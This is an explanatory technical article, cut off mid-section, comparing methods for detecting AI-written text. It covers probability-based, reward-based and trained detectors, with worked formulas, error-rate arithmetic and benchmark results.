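# Detecting text written by an unknown language model: reward-model, probability-based and trained detectors compared

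## What detectors measure and how they are scored

AI-text detection means deciding, from the words alone, whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A language model is a program that learns from a very large collection of writing to predict what comes next, and it writes by making these predictions one after another. Research on detection began a little before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but most of the demand came after.

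Schools have an obvious use for detectors, but Altavena (2026), in *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help*, found that although most US states have published AI guidance for schools, few of the documents contain concrete ways to prevent or detect cheating. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ran a commercial detector over every submission to one of its tracks in 2026 and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review, according to Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. Online platforms also have reasons to detect AI text. The programming site Stack Overflow temporarily banned ChatGPT's answers because too many were wrong (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*), and shops want product reviews from actual customers (Jabarian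 and Imas, 2025, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*).

In almost all of these settings, nobody knows the *source model*, the language model that wrote the text under test. Students who hide their use of a chatbot do not name it. People who run bots or write fake reviews can choose among many models, and Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* to argue for detectors that do not depend on one model. The available models also keep changing. Nakajima and Mizuno tested 23 model versions from three vendors, all released between June 2023 and August 2026. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the model's operator builds into its output, would avoid the problem only if the operator cooperates. The multilingual benchmark *DetectRL-X* (2026) leaves watermarking out for roughly this reason.

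### Tokens, log-probability and perplexity

Language models process text as *tokens*: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Take the invented sentence "The soup was cold." and suppose that a model splits it into five tokens with these probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it:

| Token | The | soup | was | cold | . |
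|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Log-probability | −1.61 | −4.61 | −0.69 | −2.30 | −0.69 |

The probability of the whole sentence is the product of the five, 0.00005. For a page of text that product would be absurdly small, so people work with natural logarithms, which add instead of multiplying. Here they add up to −9.90, an average of −1.98 per token. *Perplexity* is the exponential of that average with the sign reversed:

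PPL = exp( −(1/L) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

where L is the number of tokens and xᵢ the i-th of them. For the soup sentence it comes to about 7.2, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Replace "cold" with "jealous", at a probability of 0.00001, and the perplexity rises to about 46.

Perplexity is a clue to authorship because models mostly write tokens to which other models assign high probability, while people make less predictable choices. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured perplexity with LLaMA 7B, a small open model, and found a mean of 9.09 for human texts, 3.39 for ChatGPT's and 5.01 for GPT-4's. But machine text does not always have lower perplexity than human text. Texts from MPT-30B, an open model without chat training, averaged 14.0, probably in part because some were generated with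 a penalty on repeated words, which pushes a model towards less likely ones.

The numbers also depend on which model computes them. When Dugan and colleagues used the older GPT-2 XL instead, the same human texts averaged 21.2. The model a detector runs to compute its statistic is called its *scoring model*, and when the source model is unknown, the scoring model can only be a stand-in for it.

### Base models, aligned models and three families of detector

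A *base model* has learned only to predict the next token of a large text collection, so it does not reliably answer questions and may well continue a question with five more. Developers turn it into an *aligned model* by training it further on instructions paired with good answers and on human preferences between answers. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns from the rankings to score any answer by how much people would prefer it. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the base model. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process, which OpenAI also used to make ChatGPT from its GPT-3.5 series.

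Post-training narrows what a model writes. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the training material as favouring helpful, polished, structured answers that raters like, which are much less varied than the web as a whole. Volunteers in a study by Guo and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to define the core concept, go through the details step by step and close with a summary, whereas people wandered off topic and used slang. When shown one English answer at a time, frequent ChatGPT users identified 81% of the machine-written ones, compared with 48% for people who had never heard of ChatGPT.

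Automatic detectors fall into three families. *Probability-based detectors* compute a statistic from the probabilities that a scoring model assigns to the text's tokens. The simplest statistic is the average log-probability. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, two widely used tools, correct it for how predictable the passage is. Such tools are *zero-shot*, meaning they are not trained on labelled human and machine texts.

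*Reward-based detectors* score text with a reward model. Aligned models from different companies all learn to produce answers that people prefer, so a high score may indicate machine-written text regardless of which company built the model. One such detector, ReMoDetect, first fine-tunes its reward model on pairs of human and ChatGPT answers, so it also learns from labelled texts.

*Trained classifiers* learn to distinguish human from machine writing using labelled examples of both. The commercial products GPTZero and Pangram are of this type, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). Liu and colleagues stress a known weakness of trained classifiers, which is that they do worse on text from models missing from the training examples.

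### Thresholds, error rates and AUROC

Detectors of all three families turn a text into a number. Someone then has to choose a *threshold*, the score at which the detector starts calling a text machine-written. *AEyeDE* (2026) gives the standard definitions of the two rates that follow from the choice:

- true positive rate: TPR = TP / (TP + FN), the share of machine texts that the detector catches;
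- false positive rate: FPR = FP / (FP + TN), the share of human texts that it wrongly flags.

TP and FN are the numbers of machine texts a detector catches and misses, and FP and TN are the numbers of human texts it flags and passes. "TPR at 1% FPR" is the share of machine texts caught when the threshold is set so that 1% of human texts are flagged. To find that threshold, a tester scores a large set of texts known to be human-written and picks the score that only 1% of them reach. With 1,000 human texts, that is the tenth-highest score. Stricter limits need more human texts. Hans and colleagues report results at 0.01% FPR, which allows one false flag per 10,000 human texts.

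The institution decides how strict to be. Jabarian and Imas propose that it first choose a "policy cap", the highest rate of false accusations it will accept, and then use the cap to set the threshold. They give 0.5% as an example of a strict cap. The threshold keeps false accusations within the cap only for human writing similar to the writing used to set it. Hans and colleagues cite earlier work in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged between 48% and 76% of English-test essays by non-native speakers.

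Many papers report a figure that needs no threshold. The *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. It can look excellent for a detector that is nearly useless under a strict cap. Suppose that a detector scores 100 human and 100 machine texts like this:

| Score | Human texts | Machine texts |
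|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95 | 0 |
| 70 | 0 | 80 |
| 90 | 5 | 0 |
| 97 | 0 | 20 |

Suppose a detector scores 100 human and 100 machine texts. Five human texts, perhaps very formulaic ones, score 90, and the other 95 score below 70. Twenty machine texts score above 90, and the other 80 score between 70 and 90. The AUROC is the share of human-machine pairs in which the machine text scores higher, here (20 × 100 + 80 × 95) / 10,000 = 96%. A threshold of 70 catches every machine text at a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. Keeping the FPR at or below 1% requires a threshold just above 90, which catches only 20 of the 100 machine texts.

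Real detectors can also have a high AUROC but catch few machine texts at a low FPR. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 that caught fewer than 20% of machine texts at 1% FPR on the same task. Hans and colleagues found that AUROC is often uncorrelated with TPR at FPRs below 1%.

The *F1 score* depends on the threshold. It combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (another name for TPR): F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In the invented example, F1 is 98% at a threshold of 70 and 33% at a threshold of 95. F1 also depends on the mix of texts. If only 5% of the texts were machine-written, the 98% would fall to 68% for the same detector, because the 5% of human texts it wrongly flags would make up nearly half of all flags.

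### How many flags are wrong

A teacher or an editor most needs to know the chance that a flagged text is machine-written. TPR and FPR alone don't give this, because it also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all the texts checked that are machine-written. If 5% of 10,000 texts are machine-written, a detector with 80% TPR and 1% FPR correctly flags 400 of the 500 machine-written texts and wrongly flags 95 of the 9,500 human-written ones, so people wrote about 19% of the texts it flags. The table gives results under other assumptions.

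| Machine-written | TPR | FPR | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 400 | 95 | 19% |
| 5% | 80% | 0.1% | 400 | about 10 | 2% |
| 5% | 40% | 0.1% | 200 | about 10 | 5% |
| 1% | 80% | 1% | 80 | 99 | 55% |
| 15% | 80% | 1% | 1,200 | 85 | 7% |

If the TPR stays at 80%, cutting the FPR to 0.1% reduces the share of flags that are wrong to about one in forty. But the TPR usually falls, because a higher threshold also lets more machine texts through. If it halves to 40%, as in the third row, the detector misses 300 of the 500 machine texts, though its flags are still much more reliable than at 1% FPR.

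Base rates have probably risen. Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools, used its own detector to flag 3.3% of English submissions as at least 80% AI-written between April and August 2023, and 14.8% between October 2025 and February 2026. Both figures include the detector's errors, and they are not strictly comparable because they come from different versions of it. If both were accurate, a typical school would have moved from near the first row of the table to the last.

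A low false positive rate (FPR) can still produce many false flags. Washington State University ran 148,547 assessments through Turnitin's detector in autumn 2024. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, the memo in which the university dropped the product, Davis (2026) calculates that a 1% FPR would mean about 1,485 false flags. This is the maximum at that rate, because the calculation assumes that every assessment was human-written. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the university's hearing-board cases about AI use ended in a finding of not responsible because the detector's output was the only evidence.

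### Three shared collections of test texts

Results from different experiments are comparable only if the texts are comparable. Three public collections of texts are common in this field. All three date from before 2025, so they include only models from before then.

Guo and colleagues built HC3, the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus, by entering existing questions by hand into ChatGPT's preview website in the weeks after its launch and pairing its answers with human ones. The English part has 24,322 questions, 58,546 human answers and 26,903 ChatGPT answers; a Chinese part is about half as large. The questions cover finance, medicine, Wikipedia topics and general knowledge, but 70% of the English ones come from a single Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. ChatGPT's English answers average 198 words, against 143 for the human ones. A classifier trained on HC3 may therefore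 learn differences in length or features of Reddit writing, along with the style of one early model.

Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) built DetectRL to be a harder benchmark. It takes 2,800 human texts, all written before ChatGPT, from each of four *domains*, or kinds of text: scientific abstracts, news articles, short stories and Yelp reviews. The source models are GPT-3.5-turbo, PaLM-2-bison, Claude-instant and Llama-2-70B, commercial and open models from 2023. Besides plain output, DetectRL includes texts deliberately altered by paraphrasing, translating into another language and back, introducing typos, swapping words, or replacing a quarter of a machine text with human sentences. Its main measures are AUROC and F1, so a high score does not guarantee a usable TPR at 1% FPR.

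RAID is by far the largest collection, at 6.3 million texts. Dugan and colleagues started from about 2,000 human documents in each of eight domains (abstracts, books, news, poetry, recipes, Reddit posts, reviews and Wikipedia) and had eleven models write a counterpart from each document's title. Five of the models have no chat training, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, and six are chat models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. RAID includes both versions of Cohere, Mistral and MPT, so testers can see how chat training affects detection. Dugan and colleagues also varied how each model picked its tokens and applied eleven kinds of alteration to the texts. They set thresholds at 5% FPR, which is more lenient than the 1% now common.

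### Text from a prompt and AI-rewritten text

RAID's machine texts are generated from little more than a title, but many people write a draft and ask a chatbot to improve it. *AI-rewritten text* is human text that a language model has reworded, and it is much harder for most existing detectors to catch. In *ARB*, Perrone and Romano (2026) had four small open models reword 1,800 human texts and also write new texts on the same subjects. At 1% FPR, Fast-DetectGPT caught 91.2% of the new texts and 30.8% of the reworded ones, while Binoculars caught 93.5% and 15.1%. When the same models reworded their own output, the two detectors still caught 78.3% and 83.0% respectively, so a second pass through a model does not erase the signal. Much of what these detectors pick up seems to come from what the model wrote in the first place, though Perrone and Romano caution that the amount of rewording also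 matters.

On the Chinese texts in *C-HAT-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), detectors of all three families did worse on lightly reworded human text than on text generated from a bare prompt. AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.626 for the probability-based Binoculars and from 0.879 to 0.730 for the reward-model detector ReMoDetect. It fell most for the trained classifier BLOOMZ-3B, from 0.998 to 0.668.

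Researchers disagree on how to label human text that a language model has reworded or polished. Nakajima and Mizuno count a human abstract reworded by a model as a positive, which a detector should flag. One of DetectRL's tests labels human texts polished by a model as human, so flagging them counts as an error. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) trace such disagreements to the share of a document's tokens that must come from a model for the document to count as AI-generated. Most datasets don't state this threshold. If a model wrote 60% of an essay's tokens, the essay counts as AI-generated at a threshold of 50% but as human at a threshold of 75%.

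## Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars: judging text by its probability

The simplest probability-based statistic is a text's average log-probability under the scoring model, usually called *log-likelihood*. A high value suggests that a machine wrote the text. A related statistic, *rank*, is based on sorting the scoring model's vocabulary at each position from most to least probable. The rank is the place of the text's actual token in that list, so the most probable token has rank 1. Machine text tends to have a low average rank. A few rare words can dominate this average, so a common variant, *log-rank*, averages the logarithms of the ranks instead.

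*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested these statistics on five open models with between 1.5 and 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). Each model continued the first 30 tokens of human texts and then scored its own continuations. On news articles, the AUROC averaged 0.83 for log-likelihood, 0.76 for rank and 0.87 for log-rank. On short stories, the averages were 0.95, 0.83 and 0.96. These results are decent, but the test was easy because the detector had access to the source model.

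### Where raw probability goes wrong

Some human text is very predictable. The US Constitution appears so often in training data that language models have nearly memorized it. Hans and colleagues measured its perplexity at about 2 with Falcon-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, compared with about 15 for the first chapter of *A Tale of Two Cities*. A detector that used only perplexity would classify the Constitution as machine-written.

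The prompt can cause the opposite error. When someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, "capybara" and "black holes" are likely to appear together in the answer. The scoring model receives the answer without the request, so it gives that combination a low probability. Hans and colleagues put this request to GPT-4, and the response had a log-perplexity of 2.20 under Falcon, well above the average for both the human and the machine texts in their data. They call this the *capybara problem*. Prompts can also lower perplexity. After "1, 2, 3", almost any author, human or machine, will continue "4, 5, 6", which has a very low perplexity.

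A text's perplexity depends on its subject and prompt as well as on its author. DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars therefore estimate how probable a text of that kind should be and compare the text's actual probability with that estimate.

### DetectGPT: comparing a text with reworded copies

Mitchell and colleagues get their estimate from the text itself. Their method, DetectGPT, has four steps:

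1. Delete random two-word stretches of the text until about 15% of its words are gone.
2. Let T5, a model built for filling gaps, put something plausible in their place. Repeat this to get 100 slightly different copies.
3. Compute the log-probability of the original and of every copy with the scoring model.
4. Subtract the copies' average from the original's value, and divide by the copies' standard deviation.

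Before the division, the score is

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

where x is the text, x̃ a reworded copy and p the scoring model's probability. A model's own text already consists of wording that the model finds probable, so nearly any change makes it less probable and d is positive. People do not choose their words to suit the model. Rewording their text raises its probability about as often as it lowers it, and d stays near zero.

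Mitchell and colleagues also interpret d geometrically. If log-probability is pictured as a landscape over all possible texts, with similar texts close together, machine text sits near hilltops. They show that d is approximately proportional to how sharply the landscape curves downwards around the text (formally, to the negative trace of the matrix of second derivatives), which is why the paper uses the term "probability curvature".

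When the source model also did the scoring, DetectGPT reached an average AUROC of 0.97 on news, 0.92 on Wikipedia paragraphs and 0.97 on stories. This was much better than log-rank on news but barely better on stories. On news articles by GPT-NeoX, the largest of the five models, DetectGPT reached 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best older statistic. Its AUROC stayed above 0.8 even after T5 had replaced nearly a quarter of each machine-written article.

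DetectGPT misclassified the capybara passage when Hans and colleagues tested it, giving it a score of 0.14 against a threshold of 0.17, even though the reworded copies are also about a capybara astrophysicist and the oddity of the subject should in principle cancel out. DetectGPT is also slow, because the scoring model has to process a hundred copies of every text.

### Fast-DetectGPT: comparing each token with its alternatives

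*Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) replaced the reworded copies with a comparison at each token, using the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens the author did not choose. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a model gives "Joe" a probability of 0.37, "Biden" 0.24 and "Donald" 0.11 after the word "President". Fast-DetectGPT draws an alternative token at every position from such a list, always keeping the original text as the context. Each draw ignores the others, so the drawn tokens need not form a sentence, and drawing ten thousand sets of alternatives takes hardly more computation than drawing one.

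The score is

d(x) = (log p(x) − μ̃) / σ̃

where μ̃ is the average log-probability of the alternative sets and σ̃ their standard deviation. One model, q, may supply the alternatives while another, p, scores them. No sampling is strictly necessary, because both quantities have exact formulas:

μ̃ = Σⱼ μ̃ⱼ, with μ̃ⱼ = Σᵥ qⱼ(v) · log pⱼ(v)

σ̃² = Σⱼ ( Σᵥ qⱼ(v) · (log pⱼ(v))² − μ̃ⱼ² )

Here j runs over the positions in the text and v over the vocabulary. Bao and colleagues found that human texts score around 0 and machine texts typically around 3.

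If a single model does both jobs, −μ̃ is its *entropy* summed over the text, a measure of how uncertain its next-token predictions were. The numerator is then log-likelihood plus entropy. Researchers had used both as separate detectors for years, and Bao and colleagues write that they did not expect such a simple combination to work so well. Entropy alone performed poorly, with an AUROC of 0.27 on ChatGPT's texts.

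An invented example shows what the correction does. One model serves as both p and q, and it scores two passages of four tokens each. The first passage is about something odd, and at every position the model gives 0.25 to one token and 0.05 to each of fifteen others. Its author always uses the most probable token. The second passage is a stock phrase, and at every position the model gives 0.75 to one token and 0.25 to another. Its author always uses the less probable token. Every token in both passages has a probability of 0.25.

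| | Odd subject, most probable tokens | Stock phrase, less probable tokens |
|---|---|---|
| log p(x) | 4 × ln 0.25 = −5.55 | 4 × ln 0.25 = −5.55 |
| μ̃ per token | 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.05 = −2.59 | 0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25 = −0.56 |
| μ̃ | −10.37 | −2.25 |
| σ̃ | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| d(x) | (−5.55 + 10.37) / 1.39 = +3.5 | (−5.55 + 2.25) / 0.95 = −3.5 |

Both passages have a perplexity of exactly 4, so log-likelihood cannot separate them. Fast-DetectGPT puts the first among typical machine texts and the second far on the human side. Real authors are less consistent, and the difference per token is much smaller. But the numerator grows in proportion to the length of the text, while σ̃ grows only with the square root of the length, so a small, steady tendency has a larger effect on the score in a longer text. Fast-DetectGPT therefore improves with longer passages, as Bao and colleagues also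 found in their tests.

Those tests date from 2023. On news articles by five open models, Fast-DetectGPT needed 233 seconds where DetectGPT took about 22 hours. With the source model as scoring model, its AUROC averaged 0.989 over news, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories, compared with 0.955 for DetectGPT. Bao and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT's or GPT-4's probabilities, so they used two small open models instead, GPT-J to supply the alternatives and GPT-Neo 2.7B to score. The AUROC was 0.96 on ChatGPT's texts and 0.91 on GPT-4's, compared with 0.94 and 0.82 for plain log-likelihood. At 1% FPR, it caught 87% of ChatGPT's stories. However, the ChatGPT and GPT-4 samples had only 150 texts of each kind, so a 1% FPR amounts to one or two human stories wrongly flagged.

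### Binoculars: dividing by the surprise of a second model

Hans and colleagues reached a very similar correction by way of perplexity. They give two related models, M₁ and M₂, the same text and compute a *cross-perplexity*, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other:

log X-PPL = −(1/L) · Σᵢ Σᵥ M₁ᵢ(v) · log M₂ᵢ(v)

M₁ᵢ(v) and M₂ᵢ(v) are the probabilities that the two models give token v at position i. The two models must split text into the same tokens. The Binoculars score is the ratio

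B = log PPL / log X-PPL

and a low value points to a machine. Human texts average around 1, and Hans and colleagues set the threshold at 0.901.

The capybara passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20 and a Binoculars score of 0.73, which implies a log cross-perplexity of about 3.0. The text was surprising, but less surprising than the models' own predictions for such a passage, and Binoculars correctly flagged it as machine-written.

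By default, Binoculars computes the perplexity with Falcon-7B-Instruct. The cross-perplexity combines the probabilities of the base model, Falcon-7B, with the log-probabilities of Falcon-7B-Instruct. This is the same quantity as −μ̃ in Fast-DetectGPT, divided by the number of tokens, with Falcon-7B as q and Falcon-7B-Instruct as p. Both detectors therefore compare the same two numbers, but Fast-DetectGPT takes their difference and divides it by the spread, while Binoculars takes their ratio. For the invented passages, with one model in both roles, the ratio would be 0.53 for the odd subject and 2.47 for the stock phrase.

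The pair works best when the two models are closely related. Using Falcon-7B in both roles worked nearly as well. When Hans and colleagues trained a copy of Falcon-7B on instructions in stages and used it as the second model, detection improved almost steadily with more training and was best with the finished Falcon-7B-Instruct.

The headline result of the paper is that Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at an FPR of 0.01%, without any training on ChatGPT. By kind of text, the detection rates were as follows, next to those of perplexity alone from the same Falcon models:

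| ChatGPT texts | Binoculars, 0.01% FPR | Perplexity alone, 0.01% FPR | Binoculars, 5% FPR | Perplexity alone, 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 95% | 65% | 100% | 95% |
| Stories | 93% | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| Student essays | 98% | 78% | 100% | 99% |

The correction hardly matters on these texts at 5% FPR, but it makes a great difference at strict thresholds, where a few unusually predictable human texts raise the perplexity threshold.

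The 0.01% FPR is uncertain because the news set contained only 2,500 human articles. Since 0.01% of 2,500 is a quarter of an article, the threshold in effect allowed no false positives, and zero errors in a set this size is compatible with a true FPR of around 0.1%. The detection rate at this FPR can also vary widely between sets of texts. On one of the paper's reference sets, the default Falcon pair detected every machine text at 0.01% FPR, and on another only 23%, although the AUROC was above 0.99 on both.

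Binoculars also misjudges some predictable human text. It classified three of eleven famous texts as machine-written: the US Constitution, which had the lowest score (0.76), Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech and a passage from the *Cosmos* series. It narrowly classified Bob Dylan's "Blowin' in the Wind" as human-written, at 0.92. Hans and colleagues point out that a model could well produce a memorised text, so flagging one makes some sense for detecting plagiarism but none for identifying the author. On essays by people learning English, where earlier detectors had done badly, Binoculars was right 99.67% of the time, both before and after grammar correction.

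Binoculars had mixed results on GPT-4 even in 2024. It detected about 90% of GPT-4's answers in Open Orca, a public collection of prompts and model answers. But when Hans and colleagues sent a sample of the prompts to GPT-4 again in March 2024, Binoculars detected only 54 of 129 answers, compared with 125 of 129 from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. A change in the model behind the name "GPT-4" may be the reason.

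### When the scoring model stands in for the source model

Every number in these formulas comes from the scoring model, but the formulas are based on the idea that the source model chooses tokens to which it assigns high probability itself. If nobody knows the source model, or its owner does not publish its probabilities, detection has to rely on the scoring model assigning high probability to the same tokens. Hans and colleagues suspect that this often holds because modern language models have nearly the same design and were trained largely on the same web crawl.

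Bao and colleagues measured how much the substitution worsens detection by scoring the same texts twice, once with the source model and once with GPT-Neo 2.7B. The table gives the AUROC in each case.

| Detector | Source model | Texts | Source model scores | GPT-Neo scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | GPT-2 | three domains | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | GPT-2 | three domains | 1.00 | 0.98 |
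| Fast-DetectGPT | GPT-NeoX | three domains | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Llama 2 13B | stories | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Llama 2 13B | Wikipedia | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Llama 2 13B | news | 0.93 | 0.70 |

GPT-Neo is a good substitute for GPT-NeoX, which was trained on the same text collection, the Pile. For Llama 2, which was trained on a different mix, Fast-DetectGPT loses much of its advantage. Bao and colleagues suspect that the small overlap in training text is the cause. Using a substitute hurts DetectGPT most. With GPT-Neo as the scoring model in place of the unavailable source models, it did worse than plain log-likelihood on texts from ChatGPT (0.82 against 0.94) and GPT-4 (0.62 against 0.82).

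No single scoring model covers every language well. On Chinese texts that six models wrote from a bare prompt, Yang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.73 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.76 for log-likelihood. Binoculars scored clearly higher than both. The choice of scoring model also changes these detectors' results on the English texts in DetectRL.

A stronger scoring model might match commercial chatbots more closely, but the companies behind the strongest models do not release them, and their interfaces return at most some of the token probabilities. Fast-DetectGPT needs the probability of every token at each position to compute μ̃ and σ̃. *Glimpse* estimates the missing probabilities, so that Fast-DetectGPT can run unchanged with a proprietary model as the scoring model.

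### ImBD and DetectAnyLLM: tuning the scoring model

Newer chat models have made the mismatch worse through their word choice. GPT-4 often uses words such as "delve", "intricate" and "commendable", which are improbable under a scoring model trained on ordinary web text. These words help human readers recognise GPT-4's writing, but they move the detector's score towards human. In *Imitate Before Detect*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues give this as one reason why Fast-DetectGPT struggles with human text that a model has polished or reworded. The other is that much of the content still comes from a person.

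Their remedy, ImBD, adjusts the scoring model before using it. They collected 500 human texts from before 2019, had GPT-3.5 polish each one, and trained the scoring model to favour the polished version over the original. They used *direct preference optimisation*, a way of training chatbots on human preferences, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training takes about five minutes, and the adjusted model then computes the Fast-DetectGPT score as usual.

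The extended version of *Imitate Before Detect* (2024) reports results by task for ChatGPT news texts. ImBD and Fast-DetectGPT were both nearly perfect on articles that ChatGPT wrote from a 30-token opening. Averaged over rewriting, polishing, expanding and writing from the opening, the AUROC was 0.96 for ImBD and 0.69 for Fast-DetectGPT. On rewritten articles alone, it was 0.87 for ImBD and 0.27 for Fast-DetectGPT. The latter is far below chance, so Fast-DetectGPT usually gave the human articles the more machine-like scores. This would happen if ChatGPT had replaced plain words with words to which GPT-Neo gives low probability. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars also fail on reworded scientific abstracts.

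Fu, Guo and Li (2025), in *DetectAnyLLM*, argue that ImBD aims at the wrong target. Preference training teaches the scoring model to imitate GPT-3.5, and the penalty makes it remain a good language model, which a detector has no need to be. They drop the penalty and train directly on the detection score. For each pair of a human text x_h and a machine text x_m, training minimises

|d(x_h)| + |γ − d(x_m)|

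DetectAnyLLM's training pushes the scores of human texts towards 0 and those of machine texts towards γ, which is set to 100. To estimate the probability that a new text is machine-written, DetectAnyLLM finds the reference texts with the most similar scores and calculates the share that are machine-written.

Fu and colleagues compared the detectors on MIRAGE, their own collection of about 94,000 pairs of human and machine texts from 17 models, 13 of them commercial. ImBD and DetectAnyLLM had the same training pairs, and all four detectors in this table used GPT-Neo 2.7B for scoring:

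| Detector | AUROC, newly written | AUROC, polished | AUROC, reworded | TPR at 5% FPR, newly written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 43% |
| ImBD | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 41% |
| DetectAnyLLM | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 78% |

Log-likelihood, which had reached 0.94 on ChatGPT's texts in 2023, did no better than chance here. This may be partly because the prompts often asked for one of 16 writing styles and partly because the texts were short, at 90 to 220 words. Fu and colleagues trained on texts that GPT-3.5 had polished and tested on texts from 17 models, so the improvement carries over fairly well to other source models. But DetectAnyLLM still missed more than a fifth of the newly written texts at a lenient 5% FPR. ImBD had a higher AUROC than Fast-DetectGPT but did not catch more texts at that FPR.

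The age of the scoring model also mattered. After the same training, Qwen2-0.5B, a newer model less than a tenth the size of GPT-J, reached an AUROC of 0.94 on reworded texts, compared with 0.89 for GPT-J. Both methods still compute Fast-DetectGPT's score, but they are no longer zero-shot because they learn from labelled pairs.

### Shuffling the sentences, and two tests on RAID

La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Luminol-AIDetect*, look for a signal that depends less on the scoring model. They compute a text's perplexity, shuffle the sentences within each paragraph (or the words, if the text is a single sentence), and compute the perplexity again. They hypothesize that models are good at making each sentence follow from the last but do not plan the whole, so shuffling damages machine text more than human text. From the two perplexities they derive five numbers, such as the difference and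 the ratio. They use each number to classify the text as human or machine, then take the majority result.

To determine which values are typical, the method needs labelled human and machine texts from the domain. La Cava and Tagarelli fit curves to them once per domain and call the result zero-shot because they train no model. But unlike Binoculars, the method requires a user to know the domain and have examples from it.

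On RAID, averaged over all domains and source models, the error rates were:

| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Luminol-AIDetect | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| Binoculars | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Log-likelihood | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Rank | 20.8% | 12.4% |

Luminol-AIDetect flags fewer human texts than Binoculars but misses more machine ones, so neither is better overall at these settings. It did worst on scientific abstracts, missing 15.3% of machine texts, most of them from Cohere's models. It is clearly better when someone has tampered with the text. When letters were replaced with look-alikes from other alphabets, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT missed 97.9% of machine texts, while Luminol-AIDetect missed only 0.6%. When words were swapped for synonyms, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT missed 70% and 73%, and Luminol-AIDetect missed 32%.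 On news in 18 languages, Binoculars missed 82% of machine texts on average, though almost none in English, while Luminol-AIDetect missed 9%.

In *WAVEDETECT*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) also ran the older detectors on RAID and got far worse results. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.84 and caught 36% of machine texts at 0.1% FPR. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.77 and caught 0.4%, so a handful of human texts scored higher than nearly all the machine texts. The two papers seem to have used different samples of RAID. The *WAVEDETECT* test set appears to include RAID's deliberately altered texts, whereas La Cava and Tagarelli report those separately. Their figures for look-alike letters and synonyms suggest how much such texts would lower an average. The strict threshold probably explains some of the remaining difference.

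Liu, Qin and colleagues also tested successive versions of commercial models from 2023 and 2024. Binoculars averaged an AUROC of 0.84 on GPT-4o, 0.84 on Claude Sonnet and 0.80 on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.76, 0.80 and 0.74 on the same models, and its AUROC differed by as much as 0.11 between versions of the same model.

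## The ChatGPT detector and Pangram: classifiers trained on one model and on many

A trained classifier depends heavily on the labelled texts its developers collected, unlike the formulas of Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. The ChatGPT detector that Guo and colleagues built in early 2023 and the commercial detector Pangram use much the same training method on very different examples. Guo's team used the HC3 collection, which has one chatbot's answers to one set of questions. Pangram's developers used 28 million human documents and the output of many models.

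### How the ChatGPT detector was made

Guo and colleagues started from RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook released in 2019. RoBERTa learned English by guessing words that its developers had blanked out of a large text collection. It does not write. It converts a passage into a list of numbers, here called h, that summarises the passage. Guo's team put one small layer on top, which turns those numbers into a probability p that ChatGPT wrote the passage:

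z = w·h + b, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weights w and b start out random. For every labelled answer, the training program computes a loss

loss = −y · ln p − (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)

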